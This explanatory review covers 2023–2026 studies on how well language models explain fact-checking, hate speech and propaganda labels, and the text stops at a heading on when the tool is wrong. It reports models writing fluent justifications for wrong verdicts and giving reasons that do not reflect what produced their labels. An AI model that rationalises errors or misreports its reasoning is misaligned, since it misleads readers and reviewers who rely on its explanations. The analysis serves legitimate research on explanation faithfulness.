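# How well language models explain fact-checking, hate speech and propaganda judgements: the evidence of the 2023 and 2024 studies

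## What the models are asked to explain, and what a good explanation would be

Researchers have tried to automate fact-checking, hate speech detection and propaganda detection with language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to an instruction. The basic output in each task is a label, such as "false", "hateful" or "propagandistic", and many earlier systems produced nothing else. Current models can also write a few sentences on why the item received its label. Researchers call this text an explanation, and fact-checkers usually call it a justification. In 2023 and 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several studies began to test how good these explanations are.

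### Three tasks and what each judgement rests on

Fact-checking means comparing what a claim asserts with credible evidence. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, collected 11,832 health claims with explanations written by journalists, and treated writing an explanation as a kind of summarising. One claim holds that children who watch at least 30 minutes of "Peppa Pig" a day are 56 percent more likely to develop autism. It is labelled "false", and the journalist explains that the Harvard study behind the story does not exist, and neither does the scientist who supposedly published it. Readers can check this explanation by looking for the study. The source websites used 141 different labels, which Kotonya and Toni reduced to four (true, false, mixture and unproven). An explanation for a "mixture" needs to separate the true part of the claim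 from the false part.

Whether a post is hateful depends on what its words mean to the people who use and read them, and on a written definition, usually one that asks whether the post attacks people for a protected characteristic such as sex or religion. No outside document settles the question. HateCheck, a published set of test sentences, counts "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful because it attacks a woman as a woman, but some models read it as one person's dislike of another. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on sentences that differed only in the target group. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. In 22 of the 30 sentence patterns where it missed the version about women, it explained that version as personal but correctly cited protected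 status for at least one other group.

Giving a model a definition of hate speech helps only partly. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), adding one to the prompt improved detection for both models tested. But when Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women remained. Models also differ markedly on the same content, according to the review of earlier work in *xList-Hate* (2026), so an explanation may accurately describe one model's notion of hate speech but not another's.

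Implicit hate speech conveys its message without slurs or open threats, so it needs a fuller explanation, one that states what the post leaves out. For the invented post "Funny how the pickpockets turned up the same week as the refugee bus," the explanation has to state the implied claim that refugees are thieves. *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) tested ChatGPT on implicit posts of this kind.

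*PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) defines propaganda for its models as communication that aims to influence opinions or actions toward a specific goal through rhetorical and psychological techniques. The task is to find those techniques. Here is another invented passage: "The minister's butchers have gutted our hospitals, and when nurses complain he asks why nobody mentions the queues across the border." "Butchers" and "gutted" are loaded language, and the minister's reply is whataboutism, which means answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults. These labels would still apply if the hospitals really had lost half their staff, because the judgement concerns how the passage influences a reader. A good explanation points to the words that have that influence.

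The three tasks differ enough that *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) left hate speech and propaganda out of its survey of 199 papers, on the grounds that their objectives and methods are distinct. These differences also limit how far results from one task apply to the others. If an explanation of a fact-check gets a date wrong, a second person can show the error. Disputes over a hateful post are more often about how to interpret it, and two careful people may disagree.

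### Label first or reasoning first

A model can write the label and then the explanation, or reason in writing and then give the label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out both orders as probabilities. With *x* for the item and any evidence, *y* for the label and *z* for the explanation:

- Label first: the model draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*), then *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*).
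- Reasoning first: the model draws *z* from p(*z* | *x*), then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

When a model gives its label before its explanation, the explanation cannot have helped produce the label. It may still describe the decision correctly, but *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that nothing in the structure guarantees this. Reasoning written before the answer, known as chain-of-thought, looks more promising. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, conjectured that it was more likely to reveal the decision process.

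This was only a conjecture because the label in the formula depends on *x* as well as *z*, so a model can write out its reasoning and then take its answer directly from the item. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* describes a stricter design in which a separate model is given only the explanation. The second step then becomes p(*y* | *z*), and the label has to be based on the explanation, which ordinary prompting of a chatbot does not guarantee.

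Label-first systems have a practical advantage in consistency. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) notes that feeding the verdict into the explanation step keeps the two consistent, whereas systems that produce them independently sometimes contradict themselves. But an explanation can also be consistent with a wrong verdict. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) inserted an incorrect verdict into the output of LLaDA-8B, a model that can fill in words at any position, and had the model complete the explanation around it. In 44% of cases the explanation contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56% the model justified the error, mostly through bad logic (37%) and sometimes with facts absent from the evidence (13%).

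Devasier also found that LLaDA-8B's verdict was fixed within the first few steps, before the explanation was finished, even when the prompt asked for the explanation first. But this is only one small model, and its design is unusual. Most models in the 2023 and 2024 studies write strictly from left to right, so the 56% should not be used as an estimate for them.

Researchers often give the model the gold label, the one human annotators assigned, and ask it to explain that label. Such an explanation is label-conditioned, like one that follows the model's own label. But the model made no decision for it to describe, so the explanation can at most be a good argument for the label.

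The order may also affect accuracy. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), changing the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three datasets, where it was mostly higher with the label first, but had no significant effect on Gemini 1.5's.

### Plausibility and two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) define plausibility as coherence with human reasoning and understanding. Plausibility depends on readers' judgement, so a plausible explanation can still be wrong.

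"Faithfulness" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, use it for factual consistency between an explanation and the evidence supplied. Call this evidence faithfulness. An explanation fails it by distorting something in the evidence or by adding something the evidence does not contain, which is hallucinated evidence. For Agarwal and colleagues a faithful explanation is one that accurately represents the model's reasoning, which is process faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same line between the two. (Hasanain and colleagues had raters score a third thing under the same name, roughly how well an explanation fits the logic of the label.)

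An invented case shows how the tests come apart. The claim is "Tarnwick has closed its library for good!" There are two lines of evidence:

1. Tarnwick library closed on 4 March 2022 for roof repairs.
2. Tarnwick library reopened on 12 September 2022.

Two models correctly answer "false". A researcher then changes the input. Model A switches to "true" when the researcher removes the line about the reopening, so its answer depended on that line. Model B still answers "false" without any evidence, but switches to "true" when the researcher deletes the exclamation mark.

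| Explanation | Convinces a reader? | Fits the evidence? | Reports what led to the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: "The library closed for roof repairs costing £2 million, but it reopened on 12 September 2022." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model B: "The claim is false because it ends in an exclamation mark." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model B, second attempt: "The library closed for roof repairs on 4 March 2022 and reopened on 12 September." | Yes | Yes | No |

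A reader can catch the £2 million by checking it against the evidence. The reader will also immediately reject the explanation that cites the exclamation mark, although it adds no false fact about the library and accurately describes how Model B reached its verdict. A reader can't detect the problem in Model B's second attempt, because everything it says is true. Only the tampering shows that Model B did not use the evidence. A model that judges claims by their punctuation will fail on the next false claim that ends in a full stop.

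In a widely used test of process faithfulness that Sun describes, researchers insert a word into the input and, if the label changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. Such tests catch some unfaithful explanations but cannot prove that an explanation is faithful, because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to compare it with the explanation. In 2026, Sun still considered measuring faithfulness an open problem, with results that vary across tasks and models.

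Hate speech and propaganda tasks often have no separate evidence, so the text itself serves as the evidence, along with any definition in the prompt. An explanation that cites a slur the post does not contain fails evidence faithfulness, as in the £2 million example.

### Who wants explanations, and for what

Fact-checkers want explanations so that they can check the model's work. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. Nine brought up replicability, meaning that a reader should be able to retrace the steps to the verdict, and nine brought up verifiability. Only three raised faithfulness to the model's process. One American journalist would click through to every source to check that the tool had represented it correctly. For this group, faithfulness to the evidence seems to matter most.

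The same interviews give reason not to treat human explanations as the ideal. Several fact-checkers had trouble saying how they reach a verdict, and one attributed it to instinct. They also acknowledged that published explanations make often chaotic research look orderly. Journalists' explanations may therefore not do well on process faithfulness either.

Platforms need explanations for another reason. They act on the label, so a user whose post disappears and the moderator who hears the appeal both need to know what was wrong with it. The director of a Polish fact-checking organisation told Warren and colleagues in an interview that verdicts without explanations "would be censorship", and he objected to large companies using classifiers that strike content without giving a reason. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a hate speech system built to give reasons. One branch looks for listed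 terms and asks a model whether their use is offensive in context, and the other asks a model whether the text attacks people for their identity or beliefs. If both branches flag a text, a model merges their outputs into a single explanation. The model writes this explanation after both decisions, so it is label-conditioned, and the user sees a tidied version of what the branches produced.

Readers want to know whether to believe the verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, some with explanations and all with evidence they could open with a click. Participants rated the evidence as the most useful thing on the screen, whether the system was right or wrong. They also found explanations helpful, and those who trusted the system more relied on them more. A plausible explanation of a wrong verdict can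 easily lead to over-reliance, which means following a system's answer when it is wrong.

### Where researchers divide

Researchers hold three views of these explanations. The first is that models explain well, perhaps as well as people do, and an early reference point for it is Huang and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT's explanations with human-written ones. The second is that models misreport the evidence, as Kim and colleagues concluded after testing GPT-3.5-Turbo on political claims. The third is that models write whatever reasons fit the label, so a sound explanation of a correct label is weak evidence that sound reasoning produced the label. All three could be true at once, because the first concerns plausibility, the second evidence faithfulness and the third process faithfulness, but researchers who hold them read the same results differently. They disagree about whether similarity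 to a human-written explanation measures quality, whether a language model can grade explanations in place of people, whether reasoning before the label makes the label more accurate, and whether explanations help readers to judge for themselves or merely persuade them to accept the answer they are shown.

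## The view that models explain as well as people do

The evidence for this view comes from studies that ask people to rate how clear, informative or helpful they find explanations written by models and by humans. Models have done well in these comparisons, first with ChatGPT's explanations of hateful tweets in early 2023 and most convincingly in a field test on the social network X in the winter of 2025–26. But the human explanations were sometimes poor, and the best-known study left out the cases where a model is most likely to raise a false alarm.

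### ChatGPT on 795 hateful tweets

Huang and colleagues drew 795 tweets at random, all with the gold label "implicitly hateful", from a dataset that ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues built mostly from the Twitter accounts of US hate groups for *Latent Hatred* (2021). They gave ChatGPT (the version of 9 January 2023) each tweet, asked for a yes or no on "whether the post is implicitly hateful", and ended the prompt with "Explain why in one sentence", so the label came before the explanation. They collected three answers per tweet, counted yes as +1, no as −1 and anything else as 0, and used the average as ChatGPT's verdict. ChatGPT called 636 tweets hateful (80%) and 146 not hateful, and was uncertain about 13.

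One of the uncertain tweets asked whether "identitarianism" had a better future than the alt-right label, and remarked that Identity Evropa, a white supremacist group, seemed to be moving that way. ChatGPT first answered that the case was unclear. Its second answer was yes, because the tweet promoted a white-centred future, and its third was no, because the tweet only asked for opinions. Each answer came with a fluent reason, and a reader who saw only one would not know about the other two.

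Huang and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to score explanations for 100 of the hateful tweets. The raters saw a tweet with either the human explanation or one of ChatGPT's three, picked at random, and scored it from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity and the human ones 4.68, a statistically significant difference. Scores for informativeness, meaning how well the text explains why someone would consider the tweet hateful, did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Huang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's explanations are comparable to those of human annotators.

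The design may even have lowered ChatGPT's scores. It had answered "no" for nearly a fifth of the tweets, so the random selection probably included some explanations of why a tweet was *not* hateful, which are unlikely to score well as explanations of why it was.

### What the human explanations were

For the identitarianism tweet, the human explanation is "non-white people are enemies". Like the others, it follows a template that ElSherief and colleagues gave their annotators: a target group, then "do", "are" or "commit", then whatever the tweet implies about the group. They wanted to record the hidden message in a uniform format, and did not ask the annotators to explain to a reader why the tweet was hateful. The statement for this tweet does not mention Identity Evropa, on which the hateful reading depends, while two of ChatGPT's three answers do. A full sentence ought to be clearer than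 a formula, so a lead of 0.71 points is weak evidence that ChatGPT would beat a person who had received the same instructions. If anything, it is surprising that the formulas tied with ChatGPT's answers on informativeness.

An older experiment shows that the result can depend heavily on which human explanations are used. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, had GPT-3 explain the correct answers to commonsense questions. Crowdworkers then chose between GPT-3's explanations and human ones from existing datasets. CoS-E contains many ungrammatical explanations (one reads, in full, "being employed applying for job"), and crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's 78.9% of the time and the human ones 7.2%. ECQA has more careful explanations for the same questions, and the result was a draw, 45.7% to 44.5%. On a different task,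 deciding whether one sentence follows from another, crowdworkers preferred the human explanations by 49.6% to 40.7%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked what makes raters find an explanation acceptable. Good grammar had the strongest correlation with acceptability (0.31), followed by support for the label (0.22) and new information (0.05). None of these correlations is strong, but they suggest that raters give some credit for good writing alone, which current models nearly always produce.

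### The tweets where ChatGPT and the dataset differed

Huang and colleagues' second experiment used the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not called hateful. Crowdworkers judged whether each tweet was hateful, and their votes were scored in the same way, from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). The average was −0.41 when they saw the tweet alone, −0.52 when they also saw ChatGPT's explanation, and +0.29 when they saw the human-written explanation instead. Huang and colleagues concluded that lay people tend to agree with ChatGPT on these tweets and that its explanations reinforce their opinion, which would be dangerous whenever ChatGPT is wrong.

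The experiment lacks the baseline needed to support the first conclusion. Crowdworkers did not judge the 636 tweets that ChatGPT had called hateful, so it is unclear how much lower they scored the other 159 than they would have scored those. The gold labels are open to dispute. ElSherief and colleagues' three crowdworkers agreed unanimously on only 45.6% of tweets, and trained research assistants later threw out 756 of the 4,909 that the crowdworkers had called implicitly hateful. But the remaining labels had been checked more thoroughly than those in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which relied on three votes per tweet.

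The second conclusion depends on a statistic that cannot be right. Huang and colleagues report the difference between −0.41 and −0.52 as highly significant, with t(316) = −13.75. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error. Each tweet's score is the mean of three votes, so scores can differ only in steps of one third. Even if the scores varied as little as those steps allow, a difference of 0.11 over 159 tweets would give a t of about 7 at most. The reported value fits the difference of 0.81 between the ChatGPT and human explanations. If it was calculated for that difference, and the scores were about equally spread in every condition, the t for the 0.11 difference is roughly 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

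The human statements moved opinion by 0.70, much further than ChatGPT's explanations did. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the human statements less convincing, because +0.29 is closer to zero than −0.52. This ignores the crowdworkers' initial opinions. The human statements had to reverse those opinions, while ChatGPT's explanations mostly agreed with them, so neither figure measures which explanations were better.

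*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result with GPT-4o and more experienced judges. It scores an explanation from 0 to 1 on whether it states a conclusion, quotes words that affect the model's prediction, names a protected group, and is consistent on all of these. Three annotators with experience in hate speech moderation reviewed 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. Where GPT-4o's label differed from the dataset's, they sided with GPT-4o 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and only 22.7% otherwise. Some of the dataset's labels are plainly wrong, such as the non-hateful label for the post "hate white people". But the annotators read the explanation before they decided, and no group judged the posts without explanations. A high score may therefore be a sign that the dataset's label is wrong, or the higher-scoring explanations may just have been more persuasive.

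### The missing false alarms

Every tweet in Huang and colleagues' sample was hateful, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. ElSherief and colleagues' dataset also contains 13,291 tweets labelled as not hateful, which would have allowed a fairer test. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Don't Go To Extremes* that the sample left these out, and they tested three models on 1,200 posts from the dataset, half of them hateful.

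When the prompt asked for a label and then a step-by-step explanation, GPT-3.5-Turbo caught 72% of the hateful posts. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that were hateful, was 73%, so it wrongly flagged about 26% of the harmless posts. Mixtral-8x7b did far worse when the prompt offered a choice between "A: Yes" and "B: No". It caught 99.5% of the hateful posts but also flagged about 93% of the harmless ones. It would have scored almost perfectly on a sample like Huang and colleagues'.

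Zhang and colleagues trace the false alarms to harmless posts that mention a sensitive group or topic, such as the news item "vandals target black women Maryland home". GPT-4o, a newer model, still marked harmless comments as toxic in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025). A model that flags a harmless post will also give reasons for calling it hateful, and Huang and colleagues' raters scored no such explanations.

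### A survey of AI researchers

Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, got a much less favourable result. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate how useful and trustworthy a system would be if it explained its labels for abusive language. The participants then spent up to an hour reading explanations and answered again. Their ratings fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness. More than half had initially chosen "highly useful", the top score, but the most common answer afterwards was "moderately unuseful".

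The explanations came from FLAN-Alpaca, FLAN-T5, mT0 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all much weaker than ChatGPT. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tried five strategies:

- a plain instruction
- an instruction with three worked examples
- an instruction with background facts from sources such as Wikidata
- fine-tuning
- fine-tuning with the background facts

They used the two fine-tuning strategies only on Llama 2, and fine-tuning with background facts gave the best explanations.

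The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Participants also read the reference explanations, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues assembled from human annotations by inserting a list of hateful words or an implied statement into a fixed sentence. Participants did not consider 38.55% of these to be good explanations, so the models may not account for all of the drop. No group read only explanations written by people, which might also have fallen short of such high expectations. The term "expert" is generous, since participants on average rated their own expertise in abusive language at 2.47 out of 5, between "advanced beginner" and "competent".

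Di Bonaventura and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores, which measure how similar an explanation is to the reference, ranked the models as the participants did. BERTScore, which compares meaning, came closest, with rank correlations of 0.80 on implicit hate and 0.91 on HateXplain, a second dataset. The correlations were only 0.27 and 0.11 for BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, and 0.50 and 0.86 for ROUGE, another word-matching score. The scores differed from the participants' ratings more in level than in ranking. BERTScore values were higher than the participants' ratings, and the other scores were lower. For example, one set of FLAN-Alpaca explanations scored over 70% on BERTScore and under 3% on BLEU.

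Even the high correlations are less reassuring than they look, because the participants were judging similarity too. After approving a reference explanation, they had to say whether each model's explanation meant the same thing. A model that gave a different but better reason would have scored lower with both the participants and BERTScore.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ended by asking 15 people what makes an explanation good. Eleven wanted it to be coherent with human reasoning, and only three with the model's reasoning. Ratings from people with these priorities measure how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithfully it describes the model's process. The same is probably true of ratings from most crowdworkers and from the raters who scored Hasanain and colleagues' explanations of propaganda.

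### Ratings in English, French and Greek

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and small Llama-based models did better in *Explain the Flag*. The system in that paper combines a list of derogatory terms with a model's judgement. The raters were 18 volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. They first labelled 1,600 tweets, then rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 for content (relevance, completeness and correctness) and for fluency. In the table, recall is the share of tweets labelled hateful by most annotators that the system also flagged.

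| Language | Model | Content | Fluency | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude | 4.24 | 4.66 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| English | Llama-based | 3.92 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French | Claude | 4.45 | 4.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| French | Llama-based | 4.40 | 4.66 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Greek | Claude | 3.35 | 4.12 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Greek | Llama-based | 3.19 | 4.04 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

These are good ratings from people who know the subject, at least in English and French. They include ratings of false alarms, so they are more informative than Huang and colleagues'. But the system writes an explanation only when it flags a tweet, so the hateful tweets it misses do not affect the score. In French, the Llama-based model missed 27% of the hateful tweets and Claude missed 9%, yet their explanations scored almost the same. The study also had no human-written explanations, so it is unknown whether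 a person would have scored 4.2 or 4.9.

*Explain the Flag* partly attributes the weaker Greek results to false alarms, because a model that wrongly flags a tweet has to justify the mistake and does so with irrelevant or incorrect details. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole reason, because the Llama-based models had the same precision in both languages (0.82), yet their Greek explanations scored 0.73 points lower for content. Greek-language models may write worse explanations even when they are right, or the Greek raters may have been stricter.

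Raters who gave a low score could say why. The most common complaint was "irrelevant information" in English and Greek, and "too verbose" in French. In free-text comments, some raters wrote that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. A platform that sends such explanations to its users could correctly label a mildly demeaning remark "hateful" but, in a fluent paragraph, accuse the person who posted it of something worse.

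### Model-written notes on X

Community Notes on X offers a fairer comparison, because its human writers are trying to explain. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they think are misleading. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X now also accepts notes from AI systems and marks them as AI-written.

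Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that searches the web and X and writes a note if it finds enough evidence. They compared the 1,614 notes it published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. With "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, politically neutral raters gave human notes about 0.79 and the system's notes about 0.10 more. The system's lead was about as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

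The system's notes became publicly visible less often than human notes, 13% of the time against 18%. Timing probably explains much of this difference. X let AI systems write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The system's notes therefore collected fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), and X's scoring method gives lower scores to notes with fewer ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The system's notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The correction is imperfect because these raters may have learned the facts from a human note before they read the system's.

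This is the best evidence so far that a model can match people at explaining. The raters were ordinary users who had not signed up for an experiment, and they knew which notes came from an AI. Volunteers wrote the human notes, though, so the result does not extend to professional fact-checkers. The system's lead was clear for health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, but small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. Raters credited the system's notes with more neutral language and better sources. But they could do so without opening any links, so a note that misreports a respectable source could still earn a high rating.

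## The view that explanations make readers of propaganda more critical

Readers may rate an explanation highly because it saves them the trouble of thinking. Some researchers instead judge explanations by whether they make people read more carefully. On this view, an explanation doesn't have to resemble a human-written one or describe how the model reached its label. Sarkar (2024) argues this most directly in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He reasons that a model has no access to the computation behind its answer, so its explanation can't describe that computation but can still give the user reasons to weigh. He proposes that chatbots show a disclaimer to this effect, followed by arguments for and against the answer.

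Sarkar also warns that people who take such text at face value may think less, so the view needs evidence about what readers do. Most of the evidence on propaganda comes from a research group in Zurich and Lausanne.

### How the tools work

*Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents ClarifAI, a tool that uses a language model to find propaganda in news articles and explain it to the reader. Its design follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. A hurried reader may stay in System 1 and be influenced by a word like "butchers" without noticing, so ClarifAI is meant to nudge the reader into System 2. In an online experiment, Zavolokina and colleagues found that ClarifAI encouraged more critical reading, and they stress the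 value of the explanations.

*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool from the same group, a browser extension that runs on GPT-4o. The reader selects some text, and the extension sends it to the model with definitions and examples of 14 persuasion techniques. For each technique it finds, GPT-4o writes the name, then an explanation, and only then the exact passage, which the extension highlights on the page. Because the name comes first, the explanation is label-conditioned.

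The prompt asks why each passage "is considered political propaganda", which leaves little room for doubt. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Skeptik*, used more tentative wording for a similar extension that marks logical fallacies. Its notes begin with phrases such as "This may be an example of" and leave the reader to decide whether the fallacy is there, which seems better suited to making people think.

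Hoferer and colleagues' extension can also supply background facts. A model searches Google, and the extension filters out websites that Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets, lists as "questionable". The model then writes a short summary with sources. The summary is meant to let readers draw their own conclusions, but the extension prompts the model for a "Misinformation Explanation" of any statement the reader submits, even a true one.

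### How accurate the labels were in 2023

In *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection*, Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina (2023) gave GPT-4 and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 news articles and asked which of the 14 techniques each article contained. GPT-4 achieved an F1 of 0.58, with a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.53, so nearly half the techniques it named were ones the human annotators had not found. The best GPT-3 version scored 0.44. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, had scored 0.63, but on different articles, so its higher score is weak evidence that it was better at the task than GPT-4.

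GPT-4's F1 varied widely between techniques, from 0.93 for loaded language and 0.78 for name-calling to 0.15 for the category that includes whataboutism, 0.09 for slogans and zero for bandwagon appeals. Loaded language is very common in this dataset, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve.

Sprenkamp and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt that told GPT-4 to reason about its labels. Precision rose to 0.57 and recall fell to 0.58. For appeals to fear, F1 dropped from 0.53 to zero. GPT-4 wrote plausible reasoning for every label, although 43% of the labels were wrong by the annotators' standard, so readers could not have used the quality of the reasoning to tell which labels were correct. Sprenkamp and colleagues warned that hallucinated reasoning could lead to over-reliance. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) is a more recent attempt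 to improve chain-of-thought for this task.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so these scores don't show how accurate current models are. They also come from an easier task than the browser extension's. Sprenkamp and colleagues checked only whether a technique appeared somewhere in the article, while the extension has to highlight the right words. Hoferer and colleagues asked users to rate the accuracy of three of GPT-4o's highlights, but did not publish the ratings or compare the highlights with human labels.

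### Five groups of readers

Hoferer and colleagues wanted to know whether readers stay more critical once they no longer have the tool. They drew on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to weakened propaganda helps people resist the real thing later. They recruited 506 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone with a background in media or political studies.

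Three groups read one article with some version of the tool and then a second article without it. A control group read only the second article, and another group read it after an overview of the 14 techniques. A week later, 424 of the participants read a third article without help.

After each article, participants rated their own thinking on six scales from 1 to 7, which Hoferer and colleagues took from the ClarifAI study. Higher scores mean more System 2 thinking. The table gives how much higher each group scored than the control group while the tool was available, in standard deviations, calculated from the published t-values.

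| What the group received | First survey | One week later | Lead over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 100 | 82 | – |
| Overview of techniques | 103 | 86 | Not significant |
| Highlights and explanations | 102 | 81 | 0.33 (p = 0.020) |
| Highlights and background facts | 101 | 87 | 0.28 (p = 0.048) |
| Highlights, explanations and background facts | 100 | 88 | 0.52 (p < 0.001) |

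Everyone read the second article without the tool, and the groups no longer differed significantly from each other (all p-values were above 0.150). A week later, the only significant difference was between the control group and the group that had seen highlights and background facts but no explanations, which scored higher (p = 0.033). One such result among ten comparisons could easily be chance.

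Hoferer and colleagues conclude that participants used the tool as a "crutch" and did not learn to think critically on their own. They suggest repeated sessions, or a tool that gradually shows fewer highlights. "Crutch" may be too strong, since it implies that relying on the tool makes people weaker, and its users did no worse on the second article than people who had never had it. But the result contradicts the claim on the University of Zurich's *ClarifAI* page that the tool "helps people become more thoughtful readers", if "become" means a lasting change.

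The evidence for the initial gain is weaker than it looks from the p-values. For that comparison, the tool's users read the first article while the control group read the second, and nobody read the first article without the tool. If the first article prompted more thought, its readers would have scored higher than the control group and then dropped back on the second article, which is what happened. Hoferer and colleagues matched the articles for length and reading level, but equally difficult articles can still differ in how much they make people think. Both groups read the second article, so the comparison on that article doesn't have this problem, and the evidence against a lasting effect is stronger than the evidence for an initial one.

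The experiment also can't show what explanations add to highlighting, because no group saw highlights alone. The closest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, which differ only in the explanations. The group that received explanations was ahead by about 0.24 standard deviations, which was not significant. With about 100 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.28 to be significant, so explanations may have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

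Hoferer and colleagues are also inconsistent about what counts as significant. They accept p = 0.048 for one of the leads in the table but describe a change between the two surveys with p = 0.015 as not significant. By the stricter standard, only the group with all three features was significantly ahead.

### Harder thinking and better judgement

Readers use the six scales to rate how their thinking felt. One scale runs from a "quick skim" to a "slow, careful read", and another from easy and automatic thinking to significant mental effort. Anyone who has to read a dozen pop-up notes will read more slowly, even if the notes are bad. Hoferer and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's users may have scored higher partly because they had more to interact with. On the adaptability scale, the top score goes to readers who regularly updated their thoughts, which would include a reader persuaded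 by a wrong explanation. An experienced editor who recognises loaded language at a glance would score low on several scales.

The measures of propaganda awareness have a similar weakness. Participants who had used the tool reported greater awareness, but they were asked a leading question: whether the tool had helped them become more aware. When participants had to decide whether particular passages contained propaganda, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Both results are consistent with the tool making people feel more alert without improving their judgement.

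The results also fit a tool that makes people more suspicious of everything. Suppose a test has five propagandistic passages and five neutral ones. Before using the tool, a reader flags three propagandistic passages and one neutral one, getting seven answers right. Afterwards the reader flags four propagandistic passages and two neutral ones, and still gets seven right despite distrusting more of the passages. Hoferer and colleagues could have tested for this by reporting correct flags and false alarms separately, but they give only overall accuracy. They also asked participants to rate how accurate, biased and trustworthy the articles were, but did not publish those results.

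Suspicion would be a poor outcome even for an article that does contain propaganda. In the invented passage about the minister and the hospitals, a suspicious reader sees the highlight and dismisses the whole complaint, whereas a critical reader notices that "butchers" is loaded and still asks whether the hospitals have lost staff.

Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, used a better measure in a study of biased news language, which overlaps with propaganda. They showed 470 people 23 sentences and asked whether each was biased. One group saw yellow highlights on the sentences that media experts had labelled biased, another saw highlights from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, and a control group saw none. No group received explanations. Everyone then judged 23 new sentences without highlights, and Spinde and colleagues scored the answers against the experts' labels.

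On the new sentences, people who had trained with the experts' highlights scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the control group (p = 0.023). Those who had trained with the model's highlights scored 0.21 higher, which was just short of significance (p = 0.077). A small benefit probably carried over to unmarked text, at least for a few minutes. Practice may matter as much as highlighting, because the control group improved by 0.21 between the two sets of sentences just from answering the question 23 times. In a second experiment with 846 people, training with highlighted phrases worked best.

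Even this measure doesn't fully separate good judgement from general suspicion, because Spinde and colleagues used F1. If half the sentences were biased, a person who called all of them biased would score 0.67. The experts' labels are also open to argument, since the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

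### When the tool is wrong

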